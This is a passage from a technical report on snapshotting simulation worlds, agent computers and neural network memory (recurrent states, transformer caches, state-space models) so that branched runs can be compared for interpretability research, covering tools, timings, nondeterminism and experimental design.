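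After loading a state, the tutorial calls MuJoCo's forward function to recalculate everything that depends on that state, such as contacts and sensor readings. Without this call, the next observation might use values from the abandoned run.

### Environments written as pure functions

A pure function's output depends only on its inputs, and it keeps nothing between calls. Many newer environments use this style with JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing on graphics processors (GPUs). Their step function takes the world state, the action and a random key, and returns the next state and observation:

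$$(w_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = \text{step}(w_t, a_t, \text{key}_t)$$

Saving $w_t$ and the key therefore gives a complete snapshot, and restoring it means calling the function with them again. This holds only if the inputs contain all the state. A wrapper written in ordinary Python may store a counter outside them.

The rounding errors that affect replays can also appear here, for example if a researcher saves one environment from a batch of 4,000 and restores it alone. They usually don't matter in a grid world with whole-number positions, but they can grow in a physics simulation. MJX, the version of MuJoCo for GPUs, sometimes limits the number of solver iterations. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the solver's first guess has a significant effect if the solver stops before it has converged, so the warm start matters even more in that case.

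Board games are easy to save and restore. In OpenSpiel, a library of games for research, one command returns an independent copy of the position. In its tic-tac-toe example, after a move in the copy, the copy has two moves in its history and the original still has one.

### Complex games and 3D worlds

Games written for people, such as NetHack and Minecraft, have save files for resuming play. These files may omit the random state or some timers, so a reloaded game may continue differently from the original. NetHack is turn-based, so repeating the same keystrokes with the same seed and program should reproduce a game. Minecraft runs in real time, so an action that arrives a moment later can have a different result.

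Another option is to save the whole running program from outside. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a language-model agent that played Mario, Flappy Bird and a simplified item-collecting version of Minecraft. When the agent died, it could choose an earlier snapshot and try again. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as much in each of the other two games.

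Saving can disturb the timing of a real-time game, so the experiment also included a version that took a snapshot after every step but never restored one. This version scored higher than the agent without snapshots but lower than the full system. Saving alone may change what happens, so a fair comparison needs the same saving schedule in every run, including the free runs.

In 3D simulators, the physics and the picture may come from different programs. URLab's *UMjSimulationState* describes snapshots for a robot simulator that combines MuJoCo with the Unreal game engine. Each snapshot contains MuJoCo's state values, a code for which parts of the state they cover, and the simulation time. Restoring a snapshot returns the robot to the right place if the values cover the integration state. None of these fields stores anything that Unreal animates by itself, such as a flickering light, so an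 agent with a camera could see a different image after a restore even if every object is back where it was.

### The computer of a language-model agent

Language-model agents often work on a whole computer, where the world state includes files, the memory of running programs, databases and remote services. Restoring only some of these can create a situation that never existed. Suppose an agent edits a Python file and loads it into a running Python session. If the researcher restores the old file but not the session, the agent will read the old code but see results from the edited code, which the session is still running.

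Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe the opposite error too. If the researcher restores only the session, it carries on with files that have changed since. There are four main ways to save such a computer:

- A *filesystem snapshot* contains files but no running programs. Modern versions use copy-on-write, which means that they leave the old data in place and write changes elsewhere, so saving a large disk can be almost instant. Coverage varies. A snapshot made with Git, for example, covers only the project folder and misses packages that the agent installed elsewhere.
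- A *process checkpoint* contains the memory, threads and open-file records of chosen programs. The usual tool is CRIU, which is short for Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace. It doesn't save the contents of the files, so it has to be paired with a filesystem snapshot from the same moment.
- A *virtual-machine snapshot* contains the memory of an entire simulated computer, including its operating system. The disk may need a separate snapshot. This covers the most, but it also copies a lot of data that has nothing to do with the task.
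- A *live fork* makes a second copy of running programs without writing their memory to disk. The two copies share memory until one of them changes it.

The usual Unix command for a live fork copies only one thread of one process, so the copy of a complicated program may crash or freeze. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by running programs on a substitute for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The substitute is an ordinary program that holds all the records of processes, files and internal connections, so it can copy them together. The method also works for programs that use a GPU for graphics or calculation, which could help with 3D simulators.

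None of these methods fully covers network connections. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses CRIU to save agents' web browsers, including each page's script memory. When it restores a browser, it closes the existing connections, and each branch opens new ones. It also compares observations and task results before and after the restore. The paper states that this comparison doesn't prove the two states equivalent when external services are involved or events can arrive at any time.

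### How long it takes

Dong and colleagues compared six methods on agents that search for ways to fix software. Each search had 30 rounds, with about 26 saves and 28 restores. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Method | What it restores | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copy, then re-execution | Files from the copy, programs by repeating commands | 313 | 14,221 |
| CRIU with a file copy | Files and the agent's process | 568 | 610 |
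| Firecracker with a disk snapshot | Whole virtual machine | 648 | 2,568 |
| CubeSandbox | Whole virtual machine | 840 | 644 |
| E2B | Whole virtual machine | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | Task files and the agent's processes | 11 | 2 |

In the re-execution method, copying the files took 4% of the restore time, restarting the agent program and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the commands took 51%.

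DeltaBox is fast because, on average, only about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files change between steps. To save, it freezes the current layer of files, puts an empty layer on top for new changes, and forks the agent's program into a frozen copy. To restore, it switches the layers back and forks the frozen copy. If it has already deleted that copy to free memory, it loads a CRIU checkpoint instead, which takes 9 milliseconds. It can also skip saving after commands that only read files. To return to a step it didn't save, it restores the last full snapshot and repeats those commands.

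DeltaBox trades some coverage for speed. It runs many branches inside one virtual machine, and they share the operating-system kernel and all files outside the task's folder. If one branch writes to a shared temporary folder, another could read what it wrote. In a recording experiment, this could look like an effect of the forced action. A whole-machine snapshot avoids the problem, and a wait of about a second rarely matters with only a few dozen branches.

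Live forking saves the most time with large programs that are slow to start. Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested it on chip-design software. Saving one session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds, while forking it took 1.03 seconds. On a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Forking also reduced the memory needed for six sessions of the smaller design, from 25.1 GB to 7.5 GB just after the fork, and from 27.9 GB to 12.2 GB once each session had made its own changes. In a second chip-design tool, forked and freshly started copies gave the same layouts and error reports, which is a useful but partial check that the copies are identical.

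*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives preliminary save times for Checkpoint-lite. Saving only the filesystem took 66 milliseconds regardless of its size, compared with 11.21 seconds for a 2 GB container. Saving 1 GB of memory and files together took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for CRIU with Podman, a common container program. These papers used different machines and tasks, so their times can't be used to rank the systems.

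Planarian combines CRIU with copy-on-write file snapshots. CRIU can save just the changes since the last checkpoint, but after a restore it normally has to save everything again. Planarian removes that limit, and its first save after a restore was 11 times as fast in a test with 8 GB of memory. On nine system-administration tasks with a snapshot after every command, Planarian added 1% to the total time, while full snapshots added 20%. Planarian does much of the saving while the language model generates its next command, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

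### Saving only the files

A researcher can leave out program memory if no program that matters is running at the time. *TenonAgent* (2026) lists four conditions for this. The conversation and the record of progress must sit outside the agent's computer. Every command must run as a new process that doesn't depend on a server, connection, shell session or interpreter left over from an earlier command. Everything that later commands need must be in folders that the system saves. The current command and any processes it started must have ended. If a task doesn't meet these conditions, for example because it starts a server that it needs later, TenonAgent keeps the computer running instead of rebuilding it.

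SPROUT enforces similar conditions. It runs each attempt in a small virtual machine, makes the agent wait for each command to finish, and bans background processes. After every turn, it saves all disk changes along with the matching conversation. It restores a saved state by starting a new virtual machine from the saved disk.

The snapshots fall between turns, not between individual commands, because a language model can issue several commands in one turn and sees the results only when all have finished. Midway through a turn, the files have already changed, but the model hasn't seen any results and has committed to the remaining commands, so there is no point in the conversation from which it could choose again. At the end of the turn, the files and the conversation correspond to the same moment.

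Liu and colleagues used these snapshots to rescue failed attempts at long programming tasks. The model reviewed a failed attempt with the test results, chose a turn to return to, and wrote a new first step for the continuation. On 113 tasks, the share that GPT-5.6 Luna solved rose from 42.5% with a single attempt to 85.8%. The share was only 49.6% when the model went back without writing a new first step, so most of the gain came from that step. The step is a forced action in the agent's own style, based on test results that the agent never saw. This helps solve tasks, but in a recording it would give the agent information from outside its own history.

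The method loses everything that was only in memory, such as an open debugger, data loaded into a Python session, or a running web server. SPROUT avoids this loss by banning background processes, so its agents can't leave a server running between turns. A researcher studying how an agent keeps track of such a server needs a process checkpoint or a virtual-machine snapshot. Restarting the machine also changes details such as process numbers and the time since startup, which the agent would see if it checked.

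### Databases, websites and other people

If a database runs inside the saved computer, a snapshot of memory and disk includes it. A remote database must be restored separately. Some databases can create branches, but Ang and colleagues found that none of the five systems they tested could complete a benchmark based on agents' searches. In a search with 1,000 steps, Neon completed 3% before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours. These searches create hundreds or thousands of branches, so an experiment that needs only ten might run without trouble.

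For databases that can't branch, Planarian uses compensating actions, which are operations that undo earlier ones. It sends the agent's requests through an intermediary program, which saves the affected rows before each change and afterwards records which rows the change touched. To go back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring old rows and deleting new ones. It rejects any request it can't undo. Guo, Chen and colleagues built this for SQL databases and assume that nobody else is changing the same data.

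Undoing a change doesn't always restore the exact state. Many databases number new rows automatically and don't reuse a number after a deletion. If the agent adds row 101 and Planarian removes it, the next new row may be number 102. That rarely matters to a user, but a language model would read a different number. If two parallel branches used the same database, changes made in one would also appear in the other, so Planarian blocks a new branch from using a database that can only undo changes.

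Some parts of the environment can't be restored. A live website changes between visits, a recipient may already have read an email, and a person who has answered a question can't answer it again for the first time. Re-execution is risky here because it can send the email twice. One solution is to hold back such actions, for example by saving the agent's message to a local outbox and showing the agent the usual confirmation without sending anything.

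If the agent needs a reply from the outside world, the researcher needs a substitute for that world. Ang and colleagues suggest services that offer access to their older versions, replays of recorded responses, or world models, which predict how the world would respond. Recorded responses are exact as long as the agent makes the same requests as in the original run. Like fixed replay, they fail once a branch requests a page that nobody recorded. A local copy of the website can answer more requests, and the researcher can save and restore it like any other program.

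A language model that plays a customer or a colleague can respond to anything, and the researcher can reset it by restoring its conversation. But it may invent facts or write in a style that no real person would use. If the free run involved a real person and the branches involve a simulated one, a change in the agent's activations could come from the new writing style. The researcher can avoid this by using the simulated person in the free run and in every branch.

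## Saving and restoring the agent's memory

A perfect copy of the world does not include the agent's memory. If a researcher restores the world but resets the memory, the network computes $M(m_0, o_t)$ instead of $M(m_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $m_0$ is the memory at the start of an episode. A T-maze agent reset this way at step 10 loses the cue. It also faces a situation that never came up in training, because every training episode began at the foot of the corridor. Some of its activations may therefore be unusual for reasons unrelated to the cue. Similarly, a coding agent with restored files and an empty conversation finds half-finished edits and has no record of making them.

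To restore the agent's memory, the researcher can either save the memory state and load it later, or rebuild it by feeding the logged inputs back through the network. Rebuilding is a fixed replay that stops where the recording begins. Each method's requirements depend on the agent's architecture.

| Kind of memory | What to save | What a rebuild needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked frames | The stack | The last few observations, processed as before |
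| Recurrent network | The hidden state of every layer, and the second list if it is an LSTM | All inputs since the episode began, or a long enough window of them |
| Transformer | The key-value cache | The exact tokens |
| State-space model | The state of every layer, plus a short buffer of recent inputs | The exact tokens |
| Hybrid of the last two | The cache for some layers and the state for the others | The exact tokens |
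| Notes in files or databases | The notes and the conversation from the same moment | The exact tokens, and every command that changed the notes |

### Loading a recurrent state

Recurrent memories are small. Each navigation agent described below has a memory of 3,072 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes, so saving it at every step of a 2,000-step episode takes about 25 megabytes.

The usual mistake is to load the memory $m_t$ and then show the agent the observation $o_t$, which $m_t$ already includes. The network then processes the same observation twice. In Ring World, where the agent finds its position by counting moves, it would count its last move twice and its estimate of its position would be off by one. The script should either load $m_{t-1}$ and present $o_t$, or load $m_t$ and continue from the action.

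Resetting an agent's memory can also go wrong, because the starting memory isn't always all zeros. Schlegel and colleagues gave their agents a starting memory that training adjusts along with the weights. If a researcher resets that memory to zeros, the agent starts from a state it has never been in.

### Stale states and burn-in

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced the problem of restoring memory in training long before they restored it for recordings. Many agents learn by experience replay, which means training repeatedly on stored stretches of earlier runs. A stretch usually starts mid-episode, so a recurrent network needs a memory to start from. A blank memory is wrong for that point in the run. A memory saved during the original run is better, but the network produced it with older weights.

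Such a state is stale because training changes how the network writes to its memory and reads from it. A unit that was high after a left cue might later be low after the same cue, or respond to something else. If the updated network loads the old state, it uses its new weights to read a memory written with the old ones. Even small weight changes can matter, because each step feeds the altered memory into the next, and the mismatch grows before it levels off.

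Kapturowski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied this staleness and designed an agent, R2D2, to reduce its effects. R2D2 starts from the stored state and then uses "burn-in", in which the current network processes the first part of each stretch only to update its memory, and learns from the rest. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games and was the first agent to beat human-level scores on 52 of them, though burn-in was only one part of the method. Schlegel and colleagues also stored hidden states, but let training adjust the stored values. That may help an agent learn, but it would be unsuitable for a recording, because the agent never reached the adjusted states.

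An agent's saved states stay valid while its weights are frozen. They go stale when a researcher compares checkpoints, for example by loading a memory saved after one million training steps into a copy trained for five million. Similarly, a language model's key-value cache computed before fine-tuning doesn't match the fine-tuned weights. In both cases, the safest course is to rebuild the memory from the complete log using the new weights.

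### How much history a rebuild needs

If the start of the log is missing, the researcher has to rebuild the agent's memory by starting from a blank one and replaying a window of recent inputs. Whether this works depends on how quickly the effect of the starting memory fades. If each shared input multiplies the difference between the rebuilt memory and the true one by $\lambda$, a fraction $\lambda^k$ remains after $k$ steps. Reducing the difference to a thousandth takes 66 steps if $\lambda = 0.9$ and 688 steps if $\lambda = 0.99$.

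But some information in a good memory doesn't fade. In the T-maze, a window that starts at step 2 never recovers the cue, and adding step 1 recovers it completely. A researcher who tried windows of 5, 10 and 15 steps at the junction would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that longer windows don't help.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the window in a harder task. They trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses. The agents had no vision and received their position and heading relative to the start, the goal's location and their own previous action, so they could find a wall only by bumping into it. They still reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never visited.

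To test how far back the agents' memory reached, the researchers discarded it at every step and rebuilt it from the last $k$ observations, starting from zeros. With $k=1$, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the window reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agents travelled 89 metres on average. Every observation includes the agent's position, so with a short window the agent probably loses its record of walls and dead ends rather than its position.

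The figure of 1,000 is only a rough guide to how long the agents remember. A rebuilt memory is like one from an episode that began at a different place, but an agent starting there might not have made the same moves. Some of the loss could come from this unfamiliar history, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with a fixed window. These agents did better than the original agents with windows of the same length, but even with 256 steps, the longest window the researchers could feasibly train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory.

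Researchers rarely have a reason to process only part of a recording. Each episode lasted at most 2,000 steps, and a network of this size can process a complete log quickly. A short window makes sense only when the earlier inputs are gone, and the researcher should then test several window lengths against a run whose full memory is available.

### Transformers and re-encoded text

A transformer's cache is much larger than a recurrent state. For every token, Llama-3.1-70B stores keys and values from 80 layers, with 1,024 numbers in each key list and each value list. At two bytes per number, that makes

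$$80 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The cache for a conversation of 50,000 tokens therefore takes up about 16 gigabytes, while the token IDs fit into 200 kilobytes. Saving the tokens and re-encoding them is usually more practical. If the cache is still in memory, the researcher can return to an earlier point by deleting the entries after it, because later tokens never change earlier entries.

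The saved tokens must be the ones the model processed. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and a model sometimes writes a word as two tokens that the tokenizer would encode as one. Saving only the text and tokenizing it again can therefore change the input. Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into one sequence, can also change the input, and some delete the reasoning from earlier turns.

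Memory is also harder to restore in long runs, because agent software often shortens the context when it fills up. Suppose the software drops an early message that forbids editing a certain file. If it keeps the cached entries for the remaining text, those entries can still contain traces of the instruction, because the model computed them while the instruction was in the context. Re-encoding the remaining text removes these traces. The two methods produce different memories from the same visible conversation, so the researcher has to use the same method as the original run.

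Some software replaces old messages with a summary. A new summary of the same messages will probably use different words, so the researcher should save the original summary. They also need the full text of the old messages to record from a point before the summary.

Shortening the context also changes the positions of tokens. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. Shifting the whole sequence by 1,000 positions therefore changes nothing except rounding. But if the software cuts 1,000 tokens from the middle, the remaining parts move closer together, and re-encoding them gives different activations.

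### When identical tokens give different numbers

Exactly the same tokens can still produce slightly different activations, because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. For example, in floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

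The computed numbers vary mainly because a server handles several requests together, and the size of this batch changes with demand. A different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also treats batch size as the source of variation on a single GPU, and tests sizes from 2 to 16. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause, since the same batch of requests processed twice in the same way gives exactly the same numbers.

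Loading a cache can also give different results from re-encoding the text, because the software may group the sums in attention differently. Thinking Machines gives the example of software that adds up attention in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs four blocks to process 128 tokens at once. If 80 of those tokens are already cached and it handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. LMSYS, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), likewise attributes varying output in SGLang to changing batch sizes and to a cache that reuses work from earlier requests.

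Changing the hardware has a larger effect. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on four sets of reasoning problems, using three types of GPU. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set. On a single GPU, differences in batching changed the output in up to 25% of comparisons between runs.

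They also measured the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens, in nats, the natural-logarithm units that this report uses for surprise. Between GPU types, this gap typically shifted by 0.063 nats in BF16 and by only 0.00002 to 0.00004 with 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). The shift matters when two tokens are nearly tied, and about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1 nats. Below that level, the share of positions with a gap smaller than $x$ was roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size $\Delta$ reverses the choice when it exceeds the gap and points the right way, which happens with probability

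$$p \approx \tfrac12 \rho\,\Delta$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.063$, about 0.3% of tokens change, so a free continuation of 300 tokens has about a 60% chance of at least one change. With 32-bit arithmetic, the chance is well under 0.1%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and also found almost no variation with 32-bit arithmetic.

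As in any replay, near ties are harmless during a rebuild and only matter once the agent starts to choose for itself. The simplest protection is to use the same GPU type and batch size for every run and to load or re-encode the memory in the same way each time. Another is to use kernels (the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic) that keep the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used such kernels, all 1,000 of its answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the kernels raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

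### State-space and hybrid models

A state-space model processes text with a recurrent update instead of attention. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input, $s_t$ is a state of fixed size, and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ control what the layer keeps and what it adds. In many models, they depend on the input. Many designs also keep a short buffer with each layer's last few inputs, which a snapshot has to include.

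A recurrent layer's state doesn't grow with the length of the text, so snapshots stay small. But the state can't be cut back like a transformer's cache, because the layer mixes each token into it and leaves no separate entry to delete. A researcher who wants to return to turn 12 needs a snapshot from that turn or has to rebuild the state from the beginning. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers, so if a script cuts back only the attention cache, the recurrent layers carry information from the later text into the restored run.

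These models usually process a long prompt in parallel chunks but generate new text one token at a time. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently, so a rebuilt state may not exactly match a saved one.

### Notes that belong to the world

Some language-model agents write plans to a file or store facts in a database, and look them up later. These notes work as memory, but they reach the network only as observations, when the agent opens them. The simplest approach is therefore to treat the notes as part of the world state and the conversation as the memory state, as long as both states are saved at the same moment.

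If an agent is restored with its conversation from turn 60 and its notes from turn 40, the conversation includes the agent writing notes that are missing from the disk. In the reverse case, the agent finds notes in its own style, but its conversation has no record of it writing them. SPROUT avoids both mismatches by saving the disk and the matching conversation together after each turn.

Databases can also have hidden state. Some memory systems rank notes partly by how recently the agent used them, so reading a note can change what the next search returns. Many find notes by comparing lists of numbers that a separate model computes from the text, and a new version of that model can change the results even if the notes are the same. The researcher should save the ranking data and the model version, or replay the original search results.

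### The identity check

The identity check for environments extends to the whole agent. The researcher restores the world and the memory together, repeats the original actions, and compares the activations as well as the observations. The observations should be identical. For the activations, a convenient measure is the relative difference

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert \tilde h_t - h_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}$$

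where $h_t$ is the original list of activations in one layer, $\tilde h_t$ is the restored one, and the bars mean the length of the list as a vector.

On the same machine, with the same batch and a loaded memory, $r_t$ should normally be exactly zero. If the batch or hardware has to vary, a reasonable starting tolerance is $10^{-5}$ for 32-bit networks and $10^{-2}$ for BF16. These are rules of thumb based on the formats' precision, since BF16 rounds each number to within about 0.4%. Deep networks can accumulate larger errors, so measuring the normal variation is better. The researcher can replay the original inputs several times from the start, under the same conditions as the planned recordings, and accept a restored run if it differs no more than these repeats do.

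The tolerance should also depend on the size of the difference under study. If activations after left and right cues differ by only 2%, a restoration error of 1% is too large. A sensible target is an error at least ten times smaller than the difference. For language models, another reference point is the shift in the gap between the top two tokens. A typical shift much larger than Cooper and colleagues' 0.063 nats is more than a change of GPU would normally cause.

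The pattern of a failure often points to its cause:

| What differs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The observations, before the activations do | An incomplete world snapshot, or new output from a tool |
| The activations at the first step, by a lot | The wrong memory, previous action or weights, or an observation processed twice |
| The activations at first, but less and less later | A rebuilding window that was too short, with new observations filling the gap |
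| Some layers much more than others at the first step | A state that the snapshot left out, such as an LSTM's second list |
| The activations by a tiny amount that stays tiny | Rounding |
| The activations by a tiny amount that grows | Rounding that the network amplifies |

Cooper and colleagues found that a changed date in the prompt can look like a hardware problem. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions at the top of the context, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, supposedly identical prompts contained different dates. This alone raised the measured disagreement between GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points, in cases that would otherwise have shown none. It also affected the system they had built to remove hardware differences. Keeping the date constant solved the problem, and comparing the token sequences before comparing the activations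 would have revealed the cause at once.

An incomplete snapshot can still pass the check. If the agent never opened its notes during the repeated stretch, the run would match even if the notes were missing. The researcher should therefore choose a stretch in which the agent uses everything the later experiment depends on.

### Pairing one history's memory with another's world

When the memory and the world can be restored separately, a researcher can use a crossed design. The researcher takes two runs, such as one with a left cue and one with a right cue, and saves the memory and the world from each at the same step. This gives four pairings. Two are ordinary restored runs, and the other two combine the memory from one run with the world from the other. If the agent's choice in these mixed pairings matches the run that supplied the memory, the agent carries the information internally. If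 it matches the run that supplied the world, the agent has left the information in the world, for example in its position.

The floor-memory experiment by Déletang and colleagues tests this without exchanging memories. Their agents walked up a wide corridor after seeing a floor tile that showed which way to turn at the end. One agent had an LSTM and the other had no memory. Both could see only one tile in each direction. After three steps, the researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall and let it continue. The push changed the world state but not the memory, so an LSTM agent that had seen a left cue was now on the right side of the corridor with its memory unchanged.

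Without the push, both agents turned correctly at least 97% of the time and walked on the cued side in at least 98% of runs, so nothing in their free behaviour showed which one was using memory. They behaved differently when pushed. The table gives the share of runs that ended on the left.

| Cue | Side of the corridor | Agent with LSTM | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
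| Left | Right, after a push | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Right | Right, no push | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Right | Left, after a push | 0.4% | 99.6% |

To compare the two influences, let $Y(c, p)$ be the share of left turns for cue $c$ and position $p$, each of which is L or R. The average effects are

$$E_{\text{cue}} = \tfrac12\,[\,Y(L,L) + Y(L,R) - Y(R,L) - Y(R,R)\,]$$
$$E_{\text{position}} = \tfrac12\,[\,Y(L,L) + Y(R,L) - Y(L,R) - Y(R,R)\,]$$

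For the LSTM agent, the cue has an effect of 99 percentage points and the position has none. For the agent without memory, the cue has an effect of only 4 points and the position has an effect of 93 points. The same calculation works with a probe's reading in place of the turns if the probe reads the first activations after the change. Later activations include new observations, which can bring information from the world into memory.

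A crossed pair can also fail because the agent's memory doesn't match its environment. An agent whose memory encodes a position by the left wall may behave strangely when it sees the right wall, wherever it stores the cue. A useful control is to swap memories between two runs with the same cue but different positions. If the agent fails there too, the mismatch itself is causing trouble.

After a blind agent reached its goal, Wijmans and colleagues copied its final memory into a second agent with the same architecture and placed that agent at the original starting point. They call the second agent a "probe", although it is a complete navigation agent and not a simple model that reads activations. On an efficiency scale where 100 means that the agent always succeeds by the shortest path, the first agents scored 62.9 and the second agents 85.0.

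The memory caused only part of that improvement. The second agents faced only the episodes that the first had completed, and excluding the failed episodes would by itself raise the first agents' score to about 66. A better comparison is with second agents that started with either an empty memory or one produced by moving an untrained network along the same route. Agents with the transplanted memory scored 13 points higher than both groups in efficiency and 4 points higher in success. The memory helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start, and the second agents skipped many of the first agents' detours, so it contained more than a list of moves.

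However, the researchers had trained the second agents to use transplanted memories. The result therefore shows that the first agent's memory contained the information, but not that the first agent could have used it in the same way. Restoring an agent's own final memory at the start of the route, without further training, would test that more directly. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because the agent would remember having just reached the end of the route.

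Agents that can see may have less need to store a map. Wijmans and colleagues tried to read floor plans from the memory of an agent with a depth camera. The trained agent's memory gave a better plan than an untrained network's on one measure and a worse one on another. They suggest that such an agent may keep only a sparse map and fill in the details from what it sees. A crossed design could test this by pairing the memory of one house with the view of another.

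For a language-model agent that keeps notes in a file, the researcher could combine the conversation from one run with the notes from another run in which the agent had a different plan. If the output of a probe for the plan changes only after the agent opens the file, the agent was relying on the notes. If the probe still shows the plan from the conversation after the agent opens the file, the conversation has the stronger influence.

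## Branching from a saved state

In branching, the researcher restores the world and memory of the same run, whereas a crossed pair combines the memory of one run with the world of another. The researcher then continues from the restored moment, called the root, in more than one way. The resulting branches are called siblings. Siblings share their history, world state and memory state, and can also share the random numbers that decide later events. They differ in one factor that the researcher chooses.

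| What varies | What siblings share | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The action | History, world, memory, possibly later random numbers | The effect of taking that action |
| The observation | The same, except for the part of the world that changes the view | The agent's response to a different view |
| The goal | The same, if the new goal arrives at the root | How a new goal changes the use of the same memory |
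| The later random numbers | History, world, memory and action | How much the future varies by chance |

A branch can vary the goal without altering the past by adding a new instruction at the root. A language-model agent usually reads its goal at the top of its context, so replacing it there changes the memory of everything that followed. The agent's earlier actions would also belong to a goal it no longer has. Similarly, a branch should change only the random draws after the root. In the simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe, a new seed at the first step gives a new trajectory with no shared past.

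### From the branch point to aligned recordings

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix a rule for choosing branch points before looking at any results, for example a random step or the step before every tool call.
2. Save the world and the memory at each branch point, and run an identity check.
3. List the arms, meaning the versions to compare. One of them should be a placebo branch, which repeats the original action.
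4. Decide how many continuations each arm gets and which random numbers the siblings share.
5. Before every continuation, restore the snapshot. Then execute the arm's action and pass it to the previous-action input.
6. Either return control to the agent or keep clamping it, and record every step with labels for the root, the arm and the continuation.
7. Align the recordings and compare them.

If the researcher lets the agent take over after the forced action in step 6, the difference between branches includes everything the agent then does differently. Clamping both branches to the same later actions limits the difference to what the forced action did to the world and the memory.

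The first activations after the forced action are easy to align across branches because both networks start from the same memory. Aligning later activations takes judgement. Suppose the agent in one corridor branch waits for a step. Five steps after the root, it is one square behind its sibling, so comparing the two at the same time step also compares two positions. Comparing them at the same square solves this, but the agent that waited has then updated its memory one more time than its sibling. Both alignments are acceptable, and an effect that appears under both is more convincing than one that appears under only one.

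Language-model branches rarely stay aligned by token position, since two commands seldom have the same number of tokens. It is better to compare the branches at a landmark, such as the last token before the next command. Some branches may never reach the landmark, for instance because the agent gives up. The researcher should report how many fail to reach it, because leaving them out selects branches by their outcome.

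The distance between two branches also needs a baseline, since two placebo branches drift apart as well. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the activations at a landmark in two independent continuations with the forced action, and $Y$ and $Y'$ those in two placebo continuations. The energy distance is

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

It subtracts the spread within each arm from the distance between the arms, and is zero only if both arms produce the same distribution of activations.

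*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) measures distances of this kind with the later text held fixed. The experiment changed one step in a model's written reasoning, for example by deleting it, and measured how far the activations at later steps moved. In the vast majority of cases, changing a single step had no meaningful effect on whether the model could reach the right answer. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) works with models that reason in vectors instead of words. It replaces the internal state at one step, lets the rest of the computation run, and reads out the result at each later step. This gives a table of how strongly every step influences every later one.

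### Sharing random numbers between branches

Suppose an opponent wanders at random through the maze. If it blocks the agent in one branch and not in the other, the two runs differ for a reason unrelated to the forced action. Averaging over many continuations removes this noise, but giving both branches the same random numbers can remove much of it at once. For outcomes $X$ and $Y$ in two branches,

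$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

With independent random numbers, the last term is zero. If each branch succeeds half the time, each variance is 0.25 and the difference has a variance of 0.5. If shared random numbers give the outcomes a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference falls to 0.1, and the researcher needs only a fifth as many pairs for the same precision.

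Giving both branches the same seed often does little to keep their random draws matched, because one extra draw in either branch shifts all the later ones. This happens, for example, when a clamped run skips a draw that the other branch makes. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe the effect in simulated epidemics, where a draw that decides whether a person becomes infected in one run might decide the length of an illness in the other.

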